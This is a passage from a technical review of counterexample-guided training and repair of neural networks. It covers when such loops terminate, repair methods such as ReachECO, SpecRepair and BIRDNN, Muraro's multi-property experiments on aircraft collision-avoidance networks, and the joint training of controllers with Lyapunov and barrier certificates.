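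The guarantee assumes that suitable weights exist, that every training run finds them, and that one value of L holds for every network the loop produces. Limiting the size of the weights ensures the third assumption holds, but it may also rule out the suitable weights. The guarantee is also far too loose to be useful in planning. If there are five inputs, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, δ/L is 0.01, and distance is the largest difference in any one input, then the box divides into 100⁵, or ten billion, cells of side 0.01. Each cell can hold at most one counterexample, so the guarantee only limits the loop to ten billion counterexamples. This argument doesn't answer the question that Boetius and colleagues left open, because their loop has neither a surplus nor a limit on the weights.

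### Why the guarantee for finite programs does not carry over

Solar-Lezama and colleagues could guarantee that their synthesizer would finish because it worked on finite programs. For example, a program with one 8-bit input has 256 possible inputs. Each failed round adds a new input to the list, so at most 256 rounds can fail. Boetius and colleagues point out that an infinite input set gives no such limit.

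A computer stores every number in finitely many bits, so a network has finitely many possible inputs. This is of little help, because five 32-bit inputs have 2¹⁶⁰ combinations, or about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸.

The guarantee for finite programs also relies on a synthesizer that finds a program correct on every listed input whenever one exists. Training a neural network only reduces a loss, so the retrained network may still fail on an input already on the list. The verifier can then return the same counterexample, in which case the round adds no new input to the list. A loop that adds corrected examples to the training set, as Zavatteri and colleagues' does, can repeat counterexamples in this way even if the set of possible inputs is finite.

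### The argument from learning theory

Zavatteri and colleagues nevertheless argue that their loop ends with high probability. They reason that a large enough ReLU network can satisfy the property, because the property consists of linear inequalities and ReLU networks compute piecewise linear functions. They then appeal to probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory of how many random samples a learner needs, to conclude that a finite number of examples is enough.

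The claim that a suitable network exists is too strong. The only assumption is that some function satisfies the property, and that function may be discontinuous. A single formula can combine the two earlier properties that a step function satisfies but no ReLU network does. This combined property meets the assumption, but the loop can never end for it.

Even when a suitable network exists, PAC bounds concern a different goal. They limit how often a learned function is wrong on random inputs. In the simplest version there are H candidate functions, one of which is perfect. If a learner picks any candidate that fits

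ln(H/δ) / ε

random samples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its error rate is at most ε. (Here δ is a probability, not the surplus used above.) For a million candidates, an error rate of 0.001 and a 1% chance of failure, this comes to about 18,400 samples. The number is finite for every positive ε, but it grows without limit as ε approaches zero. A network that violates its property on one input in a thousand would meet this standard, and the verifier would still reject it.

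PAC bounds also normally assume that all samples come independently from the same distribution, but in the loop the verifier chooses each input because the current network fails there. The labels depend on the network too, since each label is the allowed output closest to the network's wrong one. Suppose the postcondition is y ≤ −1 or y ≥ 1. If the network outputs −0.2 at some input, the corrected label is −1, but if a later network outputs 0.2 at the same input, the label is 1. The training set then contains contradictory examples, and no fixed rule generated them.

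A network may well learn more from inputs chosen by a verifier than from random ones, so the loop could perform better than a PAC bound suggests, though the bound doesn't prove this.

A probabilistic guarantee might instead come from the new random weights that Zavatteri and colleagues use to start each round. If each new network had at least a probability p of satisfying the property, whatever had happened in earlier rounds, the loop would end with probability 1, after at most 1/p rounds on average, or ten if p = 0.1. However, PAC learning doesn't provide such a p, and p is zero for a network that is too small. Zavatteri and colleagues describe their theoretical work as unfinished. They expect to prove convergence for some classes of properties, with a number of rounds that depends on the network and the size of the property.

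### When training stops before the verifier accepts

In the cases so far, every rejection came with a real violation that training can correct. But an incomplete verifier can also reject a network that has no violations, which may leave nothing to train on. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) analyses how a loop gets stuck in this way.

A contraction metric is a way of measuring distance, possibly different at each point, under which nearby trajectories of a system approach each other at a given rate. It is a certificate for a fixed system, so the loop trains the metric rather than a controller. The metric is valid if h(x) ≤ 0 throughout a bounded region, where h(x) is the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from the metric and the system's dynamics.

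The verifier evaluates h only at the points of a grid. Every point in the region is within a distance τ of some grid point, and h changes by at most L per unit of distance. If h ≤ −Lτ at every grid point, then h ≤ 0 everywhere, and the verifier accepts. If not, it returns the grid points that failed this stricter test. The training loss is the average over the training points of

max(0, h(x) + ε),

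which is zero as soon as h ≤ −ε at all of them.

The trouble starts when ε is smaller than Lτ. Take L = 10 and τ = 0.02, so that the verifier requires h ≤ −0.2 at the grid points, and let ε = 0.05. Suppose training has reached a metric with h = −0.1 everywhere. The metric is valid, but the verifier rejects it and returns some grid points. At those points the loss is max(0, −0.1 + 0.05) = 0, so its gradient is zero too and the weights stay where they are. Every later round repeats this. (Momentum left over from earlier training steps could still move the weights, but Preciado's loop resets it in each round.)

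Preciado matches the training margin to the verifier's requirement by setting ε, before each retraining, to the larger of γLτ and a fixed minimum, with γ slightly above 1. With γ = 1.1, ε becomes 0.22, the loss at h = −0.1 becomes 0.12, and training resumes. This removes the stall for that metric, but L can change during retraining. If L rises to 12, the verifier requires h ≤ −0.24, and a metric that has just reached −0.22 fails again.

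Training can even meet the new margin without making any progress. Multiplying a metric by 2.2 changes h from −0.1 to −0.22, which satisfies the training requirement, but it also raises L from 10 to 22, so the verifier now requires −0.44. Preciado proves that this cycle can repeat forever if the family of metrics allows such scaling. To prevent this, the loop divides h by the trace of the metric (the sum of its diagonal entries), so scaling has no effect. The metrics in the main experiments have a fixed minimum size and generally don't allow pure scaling. Some runs with a matched margin still diverged, because the metric's shape rather than its scale drove L up.

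The evidence that these remedies help in practice is weak. In matched tests on a polynomial system, neither the matched margin nor the division by the trace produced more certified metrics within the budgets tried. Another option is a finer grid, which changes the verifier's requirement but not the metric. For a square region with sides of length 4, L = 10 and h = −0.1, Preciado's formula gives 284 grid points per axis, or about 81,000 in total. With four state variables instead of two, it gives 401 per axis, or about 26 billion in total.

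A complete verifier can't cause this stall, because every input it returns is a real violation with a positive loss. An incomplete verifier can cause it. With several properties, a single training margin may be large enough for some and too small for others, and each property would then need a margin matched to its own check.

Preciado also proves that an idealised version of the loop ends. The proof assumes that one value of L holds for all metrics in the family, that ε is at least Lτ, and that some metric meets that margin at every point that could enter the training set. It also assumes that, in every round, training produces a metric that meets the margin at all the saved points. Each rejection then adds a new grid point, so the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of grid points. This is the same counting argument as for the surplus, with a grid in place of small cells. Preciado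 warns that the bound can be enormous and that ordinary gradient training does not satisfy the assumptions.

### Repair with committed constraints

Kresse and colleagues guarantee that the loop ends by making the set of possible controllers finite. Each controller divides the state space into finitely many cells and assigns each cell one of finitely many actions. A designer can still train such a controller by gradient descent, but the result is a circuit of small lookup tables rather than a ReLU network. The repair method, ReachECO, changes the actions in selected cells without retraining.

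ReachECO works on the closed loop. It begins with boxes that cover all the starting states and computes, one control step at a time, boxes that contain every state the system could reach. If a box could lead to an unsafe state, the repair proceeds as follows:

1. Search for other actions from that box that keep the system safe.
2. If there are none, go back one time step and look for a safe continuation that is one step longer. A car that is already too close to an obstacle, for example, has to brake earlier.
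3. Store all the safe continuations found as a constraint on the actions in the cells they pass through.
4. Use a solver to choose one action per cell so that the controller satisfies the new constraint and all the constraints from earlier repairs, which are the committed constraints.
5. Resume the verification from the earliest time step that the change could affect.

Constraints from different failures can conflict, for example when one requires braking in a cell where another requires acceleration. When this happens, ReachECO moves some of the conflicting constraints back in time to look for an earlier intervention. It may drop a committed constraint that doesn't start at the initial states to make room for one that does, but it never drops one that does. If the constraints at the initial states cannot all be satisfied together, or if no safe continuation exists from there, it returns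 "unknown".

The proof that the loop ends is based on counting controllers rather than inputs. With A alternative actions and Q cells, there are at most (A + 1)^Q controllers. Each new constraint rules out at least the current controller, which caused the failure, so the set of controllers that satisfy all the constraints shrinks. This set may grow again when ReachECO drops a committed constraint, but then the set of controllers that satisfy the constraints at the initial states shrinks. That second set never grows, so the loop must end.

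The proof that the loop ends assumes finitely many starting boxes, cells, alternative actions and time steps, and a solver that always finds a joint solution when one exists. The loop can end with the answer "unknown", so ending doesn't guarantee success. If ReachECO searches every possible action, it succeeds whenever some controller on the same cells would pass the same checks, but Kresse and colleagues call such a search "largely aspirational" because there can be so many actions. The bound doesn't give a running time. One of their controllers has more than 330 million cells, and with just one alternative action per cell, the number of possible controllers would have about a hundred million digits.

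This kind of repair changes the action in one cell without altering shared weights, so the actions in all other cells stay the same and the interference described in the previous section can't occur inside the controller. A change can still affect safety elsewhere by sending the system into different states. ReachECO therefore verifies the controller again after each repair. The method can handle several safety properties if the unsafe set includes every state that violates any of them. In one experiment, the unsafe set combines two obstacles with a limit on a car's heading.

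Kresse and colleagues tested nine controllers, and all nine passed verification at the end.

| Task | Unsafe simulated runs before repair | Size of the change | Time for verification and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, 5 controllers | 12–33% | 12.6% of states on average | 19 seconds on average |
| Spacecraft docking, 3 controllers | 0%, 0% and 24% | 5, 0 and 3,309 cells | 0.25, 0.38 and 1.09 hours |
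| Car avoiding two obstacles, 1 controller | None in 1,000 | 39 cells | 42 seconds |

The car had no collisions in 1,000 simulated runs, but verification failed at the third time step. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the repair removed a rare danger that the simulations missed or one that existed only in the overestimated boxes. All three systems are small, with two state variables for cruise control and four for each of the others.

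Going back to earlier time steps is slow, and much of the time it takes depends on how much information ReachECO has about states from which a crash is unavoidable. In cruise control with starting distances up to 30 metres, repair took an average of 163 seconds when ReachECO collected no such states, 29 seconds when it collected them during the repair, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set from the start.

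Kresse and colleagues also built two loops that retrain the whole controller on the failures a verifier finds, and gave them the exact set as well. With starting distances up to 100 metres, ReachECO took 2 seconds and changed the output in 8% of states. Retraining the same kind of controller took 25 seconds and changed 97%. Retraining ReLU networks took about 1,760 seconds and changed 48%, but these started from a different network, so the comparison is less direct. Both retraining loops ended with a proof of safety, although neither was guaranteed to. Another method fine-tuned the ReLU network with a reward for keeping its distance, but the reward did not use the exact set. All five runs still produced collisions in simulation.

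## Experiments on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with several properties

The guarantees in the previous section hardly apply to ordinary ReLU networks, so experiments are needed to test whether one network can satisfy several properties. Muraro ran the train-and-verify loop on 40 HorizontalCAS networks with six properties at once, and proved all six in every run. There is less evidence for other repair methods, because their developers mostly tested one property at a time.

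### Six properties on forty networks

Muraro's networks have the same inputs and outputs as Julian and Kochenderfer's but are about twice as large, with 248 ReLUs in five hidden layers. Each network was trained with 1,000 passes through 53,792 input-output pairs from the HorizontalCAS decision table. The training loss weights an error four times as heavily if it lowers the correct advisory's score, because such an error can change the advice.

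The loop runs as described earlier, with a separate check for each property and one pass of retraining per round. The verifier is Marabou, and Muraro makes ten training points from each corrected counterexample.

All ten points have the same input. Muraro varies only the scores, by random amounts of up to 0.05, and keeps the versions that still satisfy the property. This gives each correction ten times the weight of an ordinary training point. It also tends to move the label off the boundary, since the nearest allowed scores are usually an exact tie between two advisories. But it doesn't spread the correction to neighbouring inputs, so the network has to generalise from a single input.

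Muraro numbers the eight properties differently from Katz and colleagues. Muraro's property 1 corresponds to their property 5, and property 2 to their property 3.

| Property | Intruder | Required advisory | Networks that failed at first | Average rounds | Average accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close, from the left | Strong right | 39 of 40 | 11.1 | 0.87 |
| 2 | Straight ahead, closing | Not clear of conflict | 0 of 40 | – | – |
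| 3 | Far away, on the left | Clear of conflict | 14 of 40 | 3.29 | 1.03 |
| 4 | Nearby, on the right, after weak right | Strong left | 8 of 8 | 44.38 | 2.02 |
| 5 | Far away, ahead | Clear of conflict | 40 of 40 | 6.7 | 1.18 |
| 6 | Close, from the right | Strong left | 5 of 40 | 13.0 | 0.43 |
| 7 | Far away, on the right | Clear of conflict | 15 of 40 | 2.27 | 0.70 |
| 8 | Nearby, on the left, after weak left | Strong right | 8 of 8 | 45.13 | 1.31 |
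| 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 and 7 together | | | 40 of 40 | 13.93 | 1.29 |

The averages cover only networks that needed retraining, except that the averages for property 1 include the one network that already satisfied that property. Muraro gives the accuracy losses in "percentage points", but the tables list accuracy as a fraction, so the joint loss printed as 0.0129 is 1.29 points. Average accuracy in the joint runs remained high, falling from 98.9% to 97.6%, but the share of wrong advisories more than doubled, from 1.1% to 2.4%.

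Properties 4 and 8 took about 45 rounds each. Muraro attributes this to the training data, since the HorizontalCAS table often recommends something other than the strong turn these properties require. Every training pass over the original data therefore moves the network back toward the table's advice. Even 45 rounds add only about 450 corrected points, less than 1% of the data set.

Muraro left properties 4 and 8 out of the joint runs because each applies to only eight networks. The thesis concludes that the 40 networks can be certified for eight properties, but it combines results from separate runs, which don't show that any one network satisfies property 4 or 8 together with the other six. A joint run that included them was possible, since their input sets don't overlap with the others, and it would have been a harder test.

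### Joint runs compared with the hardest single property

Muraro concludes that a joint run takes about as many rounds as the hardest property would take alone, comparing the joint average of 13.93 rounds with 11.1 for property 1. But property 1 isn't the hardest for every network, so a fairer comparison uses each network's highest single-property count. These counts average 12.95, about one round fewer than the joint runs. In 29 of the 40 networks, the joint run was within three rounds of the hardest single property.

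So the claim holds fairly well for most networks, but some of the others are far off.

| Previous advisory and time | Rounds for 1 alone | 3 alone | 5 alone | 6 alone | 7 alone | Joint rounds | Joint accuracy loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak left, 20 s | 27 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 49 | 1.5 |
| Weak left, 30 s | 1 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 1 | 38 | 8.1 |
| Weak left, 40 s | 57 | 0 | 10 | 27 | 5 | 6 | 0.4 |
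| Weak right, 15 s | 3 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 24 | 1.2 |
| Weak right, 60 s | 20 | 2 | 10 | 29 | 0 | 15 | 0.9 |
| Strong left, 60 s | 13 | 0 | 21 | 3 | 1 | 36 | 1.5 |

The joint run took more rounds than the hardest single property for 22 of the 40 networks, the same number for 8 and fewer for 10. For weak left and 30 seconds, no property took more than 5 rounds alone, but the joint run took 38. For weak left and 40 seconds, property 1 took 57 rounds alone, but the joint run satisfied all six properties after 6 rounds.

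A network that passes the joint check also satisfies property 1, so the joint run could never be shorter than the run for property 1 if both went through the same sequence of networks. The sequences differ because the joint run adds training points for the other properties, which may help or hinder, and because the order of the training data and the sampled labels are random in both runs. Muraro reports only one run of each kind per network, which is too few to separate these two effects.

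Chance alone could produce joint runs this long. If every round had the same 1-in-13.9 probability of success, two or three of the 40 networks would, on average, need 38 rounds or more. Three did, taking 38, 41 and 49 rounds. This model is crude, since it also predicts that about eight networks would finish within three rounds, and none did. Still, a long joint run is not by itself evidence that the properties interfered with each other.

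Properties 1 and 6 seem the most likely pair to interfere, because they require opposite turns for intruders at the same close range and their bearings are only 0.4 radians apart. Repairs interfered with each other in a similar case, Yang and colleagues' rocket controller. In the five of Muraro's networks that violated both properties at the start, the joint run averaged 23.6 rounds and the hardest single property averaged 25.4. The joint run was longer in three of the five and shorter in two. This gives no sign that the opposite requirements slowed training, though five networks are too few to rule it out.

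Muraro didn't test the obvious alternative of repairing the properties one after another. Over the 40 networks, the separate runs for the six properties took 857 rounds in total, and the joint runs took 557. The joint run took fewer rounds than the separate runs combined for 34 networks and more for four. These figures give only a rough estimate of how many rounds pooling the counterexamples saves, because every separate run started from the original network. If the properties were repaired in sequence, a later repair could break an earlier property and add rounds, or happen to fix another property and save some.

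The largest accuracy loss in a joint run was 8.1 points, for weak left and 30 seconds. No other joint run lost more than 2.2 points. Retraining for a single property can cause a similar loss, so the 8.1-point loss should not be attributed to the number of properties. The network for weak right and 10 seconds lost 9.1 points when Muraro retrained it for property 5 alone, but only 1.3 in the joint run. The loop stops at the first network that passes verification, whatever its accuracy, and accuracy can vary from one iteration to the next. A designer could avoid such outliers by continuing the loop until a network both passes verification and meets a minimum accuracy.

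### What the forty proofs cover

The properties cover a tiny part of the input range. For property 1, the distance spans 150 of 56,000 feet, the bearing 0.2 radians of a full circle and the heading 0.005 radians. Together that is

(150 / 56,000) × (0.2 / 2π) × (0.005 / 2π) ≈ 7 × 10⁻⁸,

or about 7 in 100 million. A test on ten million uniformly random inputs would hit this region less than once on average. Accuracy on ordinary test data therefore reveals almost nothing about whether property 1 holds, and a proof of property 1 reveals almost nothing about the rest of the input range.

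The regions themselves may also contain a mistake. For property 1, Muraro lists headings from 3.141592 to 3.141592 + 0.005 radians. The stated range of headings ends at 180 degrees, or about 3.1415927 radians, so nearly all of this interval lies outside it. The same is true of the other properties in the joint run except property 2. A heading just above π describes the same direction as one just above −π, but the network receives them as different numbers and can give different scores for the two.

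This could be a printing error. In Katz and colleagues' version of property 1, the interval starts at −3.141592, and Muraro's bearing range for property 2 runs from 0.06 to 0.06, which is evidently missing a minus sign. But if the verifier used the printed headings, the proofs cover almost no inputs that the networks would receive in use.

The specification is also fairly easy to satisfy. Three of the six properties require "clear of conflict" for distant intruders, and property 5 overlaps with both 3 and 7, so a correction for one property can help with another. Each network initially violated only two to four of the six properties, so retraining only had to preserve the others. The joint runs show that the loop can satisfy several compatible properties in a small network, but not how well it would work with a more restrictive specification.

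### SpecRepair's penalty method

SpecRepair, by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, is the penalty method described earlier. It sets the penalty weights as follows:

1. Find counterexamples with the falsifier and give each one a weight of 1.
2. Train the network on the original loss plus the weighted violations.
3. Check the listed counterexamples again. Double the weight of each one that still violates its property, and return to step 2 if there are any.
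4. Return to step 1 for new counterexamples, and run the verifier once the falsifier finds none.

A model with a single weight t shows why the doubling works. Suppose the original loss is t² and the counterexample requires t ≥ 1. Training then minimises

t² + μ · max(0, 1 − t).

With μ = 1, the minimum is at t = 0.5, so the violation remains. Doubling μ to 2 moves the minimum to t = 1 and removes the violation. Any larger μ also gives t = 1, so overshooting the smallest sufficient weight does no harm. But the repaired model only just satisfies the requirement, so later retraining could make it violate the requirement again.

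With several properties, separate weights let training increase the penalty for a persistent violation without increasing the others. If training on one counterexample causes another on the list to fail again, the penalty for the second one returns. However, Bauer-Marquart and colleagues describe each repair step as using the counterexamples from the latest search, so an older counterexample that training has already fixed has no penalty to keep it fixed unless the search finds it again.

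Bauer-Marquart and colleagues tested the method on 36 ACAS Xu cases, each with a limit of three hours. They compared it with tools including DL2, which adds logical constraints to the training loss but gives no guarantee, and nRepair, which keeps the original network and sends inputs from violated regions to modified copies. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2020) introduced nRepair in *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly*. The property numbers below are those of Katz and colleagues.

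| Specification | Cases | SpecRepair | nRepair | DL2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 2 | 33 networks | 28 repaired | 29 repaired | 3 repaired |
| Property 7 | 1 network | Verifier undecided | Timed out | Failed |
| Property 8 | 1 network | Timed out | Verifier undecided | Failed |
| Properties 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8 together | 1 network | Timed out | Timed out | Failed |

All 28 of SpecRepair's successes concern property 2, whose violations Katz and colleagues reported as acceptable behaviour. SpecRepair failed the only test with several properties, but property 8 could account for the whole failure, because SpecRepair also timed out on property 8 alone for the same network. It repaired property 2 alone on that network without difficulty. Testing whether the combination matters would require a network on which SpecRepair can repair each property separately.

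In the 35 single-property cases, SpecRepair verified only the property it was repairing. Properties 1, 3 and 4 also apply to all the networks repaired for property 2, but Bauer-Marquart and colleagues don't report whether these still held after the repair. Because the original training data are not public, they measured how often the repaired and original networks gave the same advisory on uniformly sampled inputs. The median agreement was 99.5%, though one repaired network agreed on only 14.5% of inputs. High agreement suggests that a repair preserved the network's general behaviour, but it can't replace a check of the other properties, because the samples may miss a violation confined to a small region.

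SpecRepair did handle several properties together in a different task, classifying handwritten digits. Each property requires the network to keep the correct label for one image when any pixel changes by up to 0.03. SpecRepair succeeded on all 100 images one at a time, all ten groups of 10 and three of the four groups of 25. Median accuracy after repair was lower for groups, at 93.1% for groups of 10 and 93.5% for groups of 25, compared with 96.0% for single images. nRepair succeeded on 84 of the single images but on none of the groups.

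These results show that the penalty method can work with many properties. They are weaker evidence that it works for aircraft controllers, because each image property requires the network to give the image its correct label. The penalty and the original data therefore train the network toward the same outputs, unlike in Muraro's properties 4 and 8.

### Training on bounds

Abstraction-refinement-guided training (ART), by Lin, Zhu, Samanta and Jagannathan, combines training and verification instead of alternating between them. It divides each property's input set into boxes and computes bounds on the network's outputs over each box. Where the bounds are too loose, ART splits the box into smaller ones. Part of the training loss measures how far the bounds go beyond what the property allows. Once that part reaches zero, the bounds prove the property for every input in the set.

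This approach suits several properties well because, if the loss adds up their violations, a loss of zero proves them all for the same weights. Properties that held earlier don't need a separate recheck, since there is no later round of retraining that could invalidate their proofs. But reducing the loss for one property can increase it for another, so training may never bring the total to zero.

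*Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) quotes accuracies of 89.1% to 98.1% for ART on ACAS Xu, and 88.8% to 95.9% for a version with refinement. These numbers come from the paper on Veritex, the repair tool by Yang and colleagues. ART trains from scratch, which may partly explain why its accuracy is often lower than that of methods that start from a good network. The numbers aren't broken down by property, so they don't show how well ART handles competing properties.

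### Repair by imitating nearby correct behaviour

Liang and colleagues' method, BIRDNN, gets its corrected labels from the network itself. It samples inputs from the region where the network violates a property and counts a sample as good if its output satisfies the property and bad otherwise. For each bad sample, it finds the good outputs closest to the wrong one and uses their average as the new label. That average may itself violate the property, so BIRDNN checks it and, if necessary, uses the closest good output instead. If a region contains no good samples, BIRDNN searches just outside it.

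The labels therefore resemble outputs the network already gives, whereas Muraro's solver picks the nearest allowed scores, which may be unlike anything in the data. BIRDNN then retrains the network to minimize a weighted sum of the error on these labels and the error on the original data. A second version changes only the neurons that behave most differently on good and bad samples.

Liang and colleagues tested the retraining version on three ACAS Xu networks. All three reached 100% accuracy on 5,000 test points, including inputs from the violated regions. Repair took 1 to 175 seconds, while Veritex took 5 seconds on the easiest network and more than three hours on the hardest.

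BIRDNN doesn't finish with a proof. Liang and colleagues estimate the probability that the repaired network behaves correctly in the sampled region as

q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u,

where q is the share of good samples, u is the share of bad samples that the repair fixes and v is the share of good samples that it breaks. If 90% of the samples are good and the repair fixes every bad sample but breaks 1% of the good ones, the estimate is 99.1%. A verifier would still reject that network. Even with no failures among 5,000 independent random points, the true failure rate could be as high as 0.06% at the usual 95% confidence level.

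Liang and colleagues use a definition of repair that requires the final network to satisfy every property in a set. They also warn that retraining can introduce new bad behaviour because it changes all the weights. But their experiments measure the property under repair and general accuracy, and they don't report rechecking the other properties that apply to the same networks. The quantity v doesn't show whether those properties still hold, because it counts damage only among samples from the region under repair.

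### How often a repair breaks another property

Yang and colleagues looked for this damage directly and found it only in the rocket controller. Other repair papers mostly measure accuracy instead. Dong and colleagues write that later repairs "typically do not undo the earlier ones", but they argue for this rather than measure it. In their method, nRepair, repairs for separate regions can't interfere because each region has its own modified copy of the network. Within one region, their argument relies on the loss usually falling from one repair to the next.

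In one experiment, Dong and colleagues repaired image classifiers around single images, then used the modified networks on the whole test set. The results show the damage a repair can do when it applies to all inputs. The percentages are accuracy relative to the original network.

| Hidden layers | Handwritten digits | Small colour photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 98.7% | 85.0% |
| 5 | 95.5% | 75.4% |
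| 7 | 65.5% | 60.4% |

The damage grew with the size of the network, so larger networks may not have enough spare capacity to avoid interference. But the repairs also altered more neurons in the larger networks, about 14 on average in the largest digit classifier and 3 in the smallest. And nRepair adjusts neurons without training on the original data, though such training would normally limit the damage. The experiment shows that a local repair can have large effects elsewhere, but a train-and-verify loop could do much less damage.

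*Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* (2026) defines a repair as successful if violations of one property fall below a threshold and accuracy on clean data drops by no more than a set amount. A repaired network could meet both conditions and still violate a property that held before, because neither condition covers other properties.

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* aims for a patch small enough that "the rest of the safety case survives", but its limit on the number of changed weights doesn't protect the other properties. Changing a single bias in the last layer shifts one advisory's score by the same amount for every input, which is enough to break a property wherever the best two scores are close.

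A related problem arises when new safety requirements appear one at a time. In *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026), a controlled system meets several new obstacles in turn, and the method repairs its safety certificate after each one. The repair succeeded for every obstacle, while retraining succeeded in only some cases. The comparison covers success, speed and performance, but not how often retraining for a new obstacle broke an earlier guarantee.

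Muraro's experiment could be used to count how often a proved property later fails in aircraft networks, with little extra work. The verifier already checks all six properties in every round of the joint runs, so logging its results would be enough. The thesis gives only the total number of rounds.

The separate runs would give an even clearer measurement. They produced 113 retrained networks, each repaired for one of the six properties. In 343 cases, the repair could have broken a property that held before it. A full round of training and verification takes a few seconds on these networks, so checking all 343 cases would probably take less than an hour.

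## Experiments that train a controller together with a proof of its safety and stability

In the experiments below, the loop trains a controller and a certificate together. Unlike the aircraft properties, a certificate covers whole runs, but the verifier still only has to check one state at a time. The certificate's conditions replace the aircraft properties, and even a single safety claim involves several conditions.

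### Lyapunov and barrier functions

Let x be the state of the system, such as the angle and speed of a pendulum. The controller π chooses the action π(x), and the closed loop then moves according to dx/dt = f(x, π(x)). A Lyapunov function V gives each state a number that behaves like energy. If V keeps falling towards zero, the system settles at its target state x*. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on checking controllers with the verifier α,β-CROWN, give conditions for a region S that amount to this list:

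- V(x*) = 0
- V(x) > 0 at every other state in S
- ∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x) in S, for some κ > 0
- every run that starts in S stays in S (forward invariance)

The left side of the third condition is the rate at which V changes along a run. With κ = 1, V falls by at least 63% per unit of time. If all four conditions hold, S lies inside the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system converges to the target.

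α,β-CROWN works on boxes, so the tutorial takes S to be the part of a box where V(x) is below some level ρ. For every state in the box, the verifier must show either that V(x) ≥ ρ or that the conditions hold. The aircraft properties had fixed input sets, but here the set depends on V, which training changes. Training could even satisfy every condition by shrinking S to almost nothing, so the size of the certified region matters as well as the proof.

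A barrier function proves safety instead of convergence. In the tutorial's version, the safe states are those with h(x) ≥ 0, and the condition there is

∇h(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x), for some α > 0.

This lets h fall, but ever more slowly as it approaches zero, so no run crosses the edge of the safe set. Zhao, Zeng and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates*, use a function B with the opposite sign and three conditions:

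- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state
- B falls along the run wherever B(x) = 0

A run would have to cross B = 0 from below to reach an unsafe state, and the third condition rules that out. The claim that no run becomes unsafe therefore consists of three properties, each over a different set of states. The controller appears only in the third, so retraining it can't fix a violation of the other two. Fixing those requires changing B, which may break the third.

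### How stability and safety can conflict

A controller may need to be both stable and safe, and the conditions for the two can contradict each other. In a system with one state x and dx/dt = u, where u is the action, the Lyapunov function V = x² changes at the rate 2xu. Requiring 2xu ≤ −x² means u ≤ −x/2 for positive x. If the system must also stay at x ≥ 1, the barrier condition with h = x − 1 and α = 1 is u ≥ −(x − 1).

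| x | Stability requires | Safety requires | Allowed actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | u ≤ −0.5 | u ≥ 0 | None |
| 1.5 | u ≤ −0.75 | u ≥ −0.5 | None |
| 2 | u ≤ −1 | u ≥ −1 | Only −1 |
| 3 | u ≤ −1.5 | u ≥ −2 | From −2 to −1.5 |

Both conditions can be satisfied together only when x ≥ 2. The conflict arises because the target, x = 0, lies outside the safe set, but the chosen rates make the conditions conflict even at states well inside it. If V only has to fall at a tenth of the rate, both can be satisfied from about x = 1.05 upwards, though at x = 1 they conflict for every positive rate. Moving the target to x = 2 and using V = (x − 2)² removes the conflict, because u = −(x − 2)/2 then satisfies both conditions at every x ≥ 1.

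A loop that trains on the sum of the violations would hide this conflict. At x = 1.5 the loss is

max(0, 3u + 2.25) + max(0, −0.5 − u),

which has its minimum, 0.25, at u = −0.75. Training would therefore satisfy the stability condition and violate the safety condition, simply because the stability violation grows three times as fast with u. If the safety term had a weight above 3, training would do the reverse. When the conditions are compatible, the minimum is zero for any positive weights. A loss that stays above zero is therefore a reason to check the specification, although the training may also just be stuck.

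If V and h are fixed, a designer can check each state for an action that satisfies both conditions, much like the test for contradictory aircraft properties. If the loop also trains V, it can sometimes remove a conflict between the conditions by changing V's shape, but not if the target itself is unsafe.

### Training on a summed loss

Zhao and colleagues' running example is a car that travels at constant speed and must follow a straight line. It has two state variables, the distance from the line and the angle to it. The car starts within 1 unit and about 11 degrees of the line, and it is unsafe beyond 5 units or 90 degrees. The controller has five hidden neurons and the barrier network has ten. Both train together on the loss

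c₁ Σ max(0, B(x) + ε₁) + c₂ Σ max(0, ε₂ − B(x)) + c₃ Σ max(0, dB/dt + ε₃),

where the sums run over sampled starting states, sampled unsafe states and sampled states close to B = 0. The ε values ask for slightly more than the conditions require, like the surplus in the earlier straight-line example. The third sum covers a thin band around B = 0 because almost no sample lies exactly on it.

Zhao and colleagues train until this loss is zero, and a logic solver then checks the three conditions for all states. They found that the resulting controllers usually stayed safe but could be poor in other ways, such as stability. One of their remedies is to add a stability term to the loss. Proving the barrier conditions doesn't prove stability, so a stability guarantee would need its own conditions and proof.

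Shakhesi, Katriniok and Heemels (2025), in *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions*, return counterexamples to several conditions. Their system moves in time steps, and an unknown disturbance of size at most w shifts each new state. If h changes by at most L per unit of distance, the disturbance can lower h by at most Lw. They therefore require

h(next state without disturbance) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x) + Lw,

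with γ between 0 and 1, so that h is still at least (1 − γ)h(x) after the worst disturbance.

The loss has five weighted terms, which penalise violations of this condition, an h that is too steep, a certified set that is too small, unsafe states inside that set, and a γ outside its permitted range. Shakhesi and colleagues designed each term so that its minimum should ideally be zero, to avoid trade-offs like the one in the conflict example. If training can't bring the total loss to zero on all samples, it restarts with new parameters.

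In each round, the verifier first checks that the certified set contains no unsafe state, and checks the barrier condition only if this holds. Training adds any counterexample to the samples for the condition it violates, so each round adds samples for only one condition. Earlier samples stay in the loss, which discourages violations of the other conditions at those states.

| System | State variables | Time | Certified share of the safe set |
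|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial system with disturbances | 2 | About 8 minutes | About 35% |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | About 12 minutes | About 63% |

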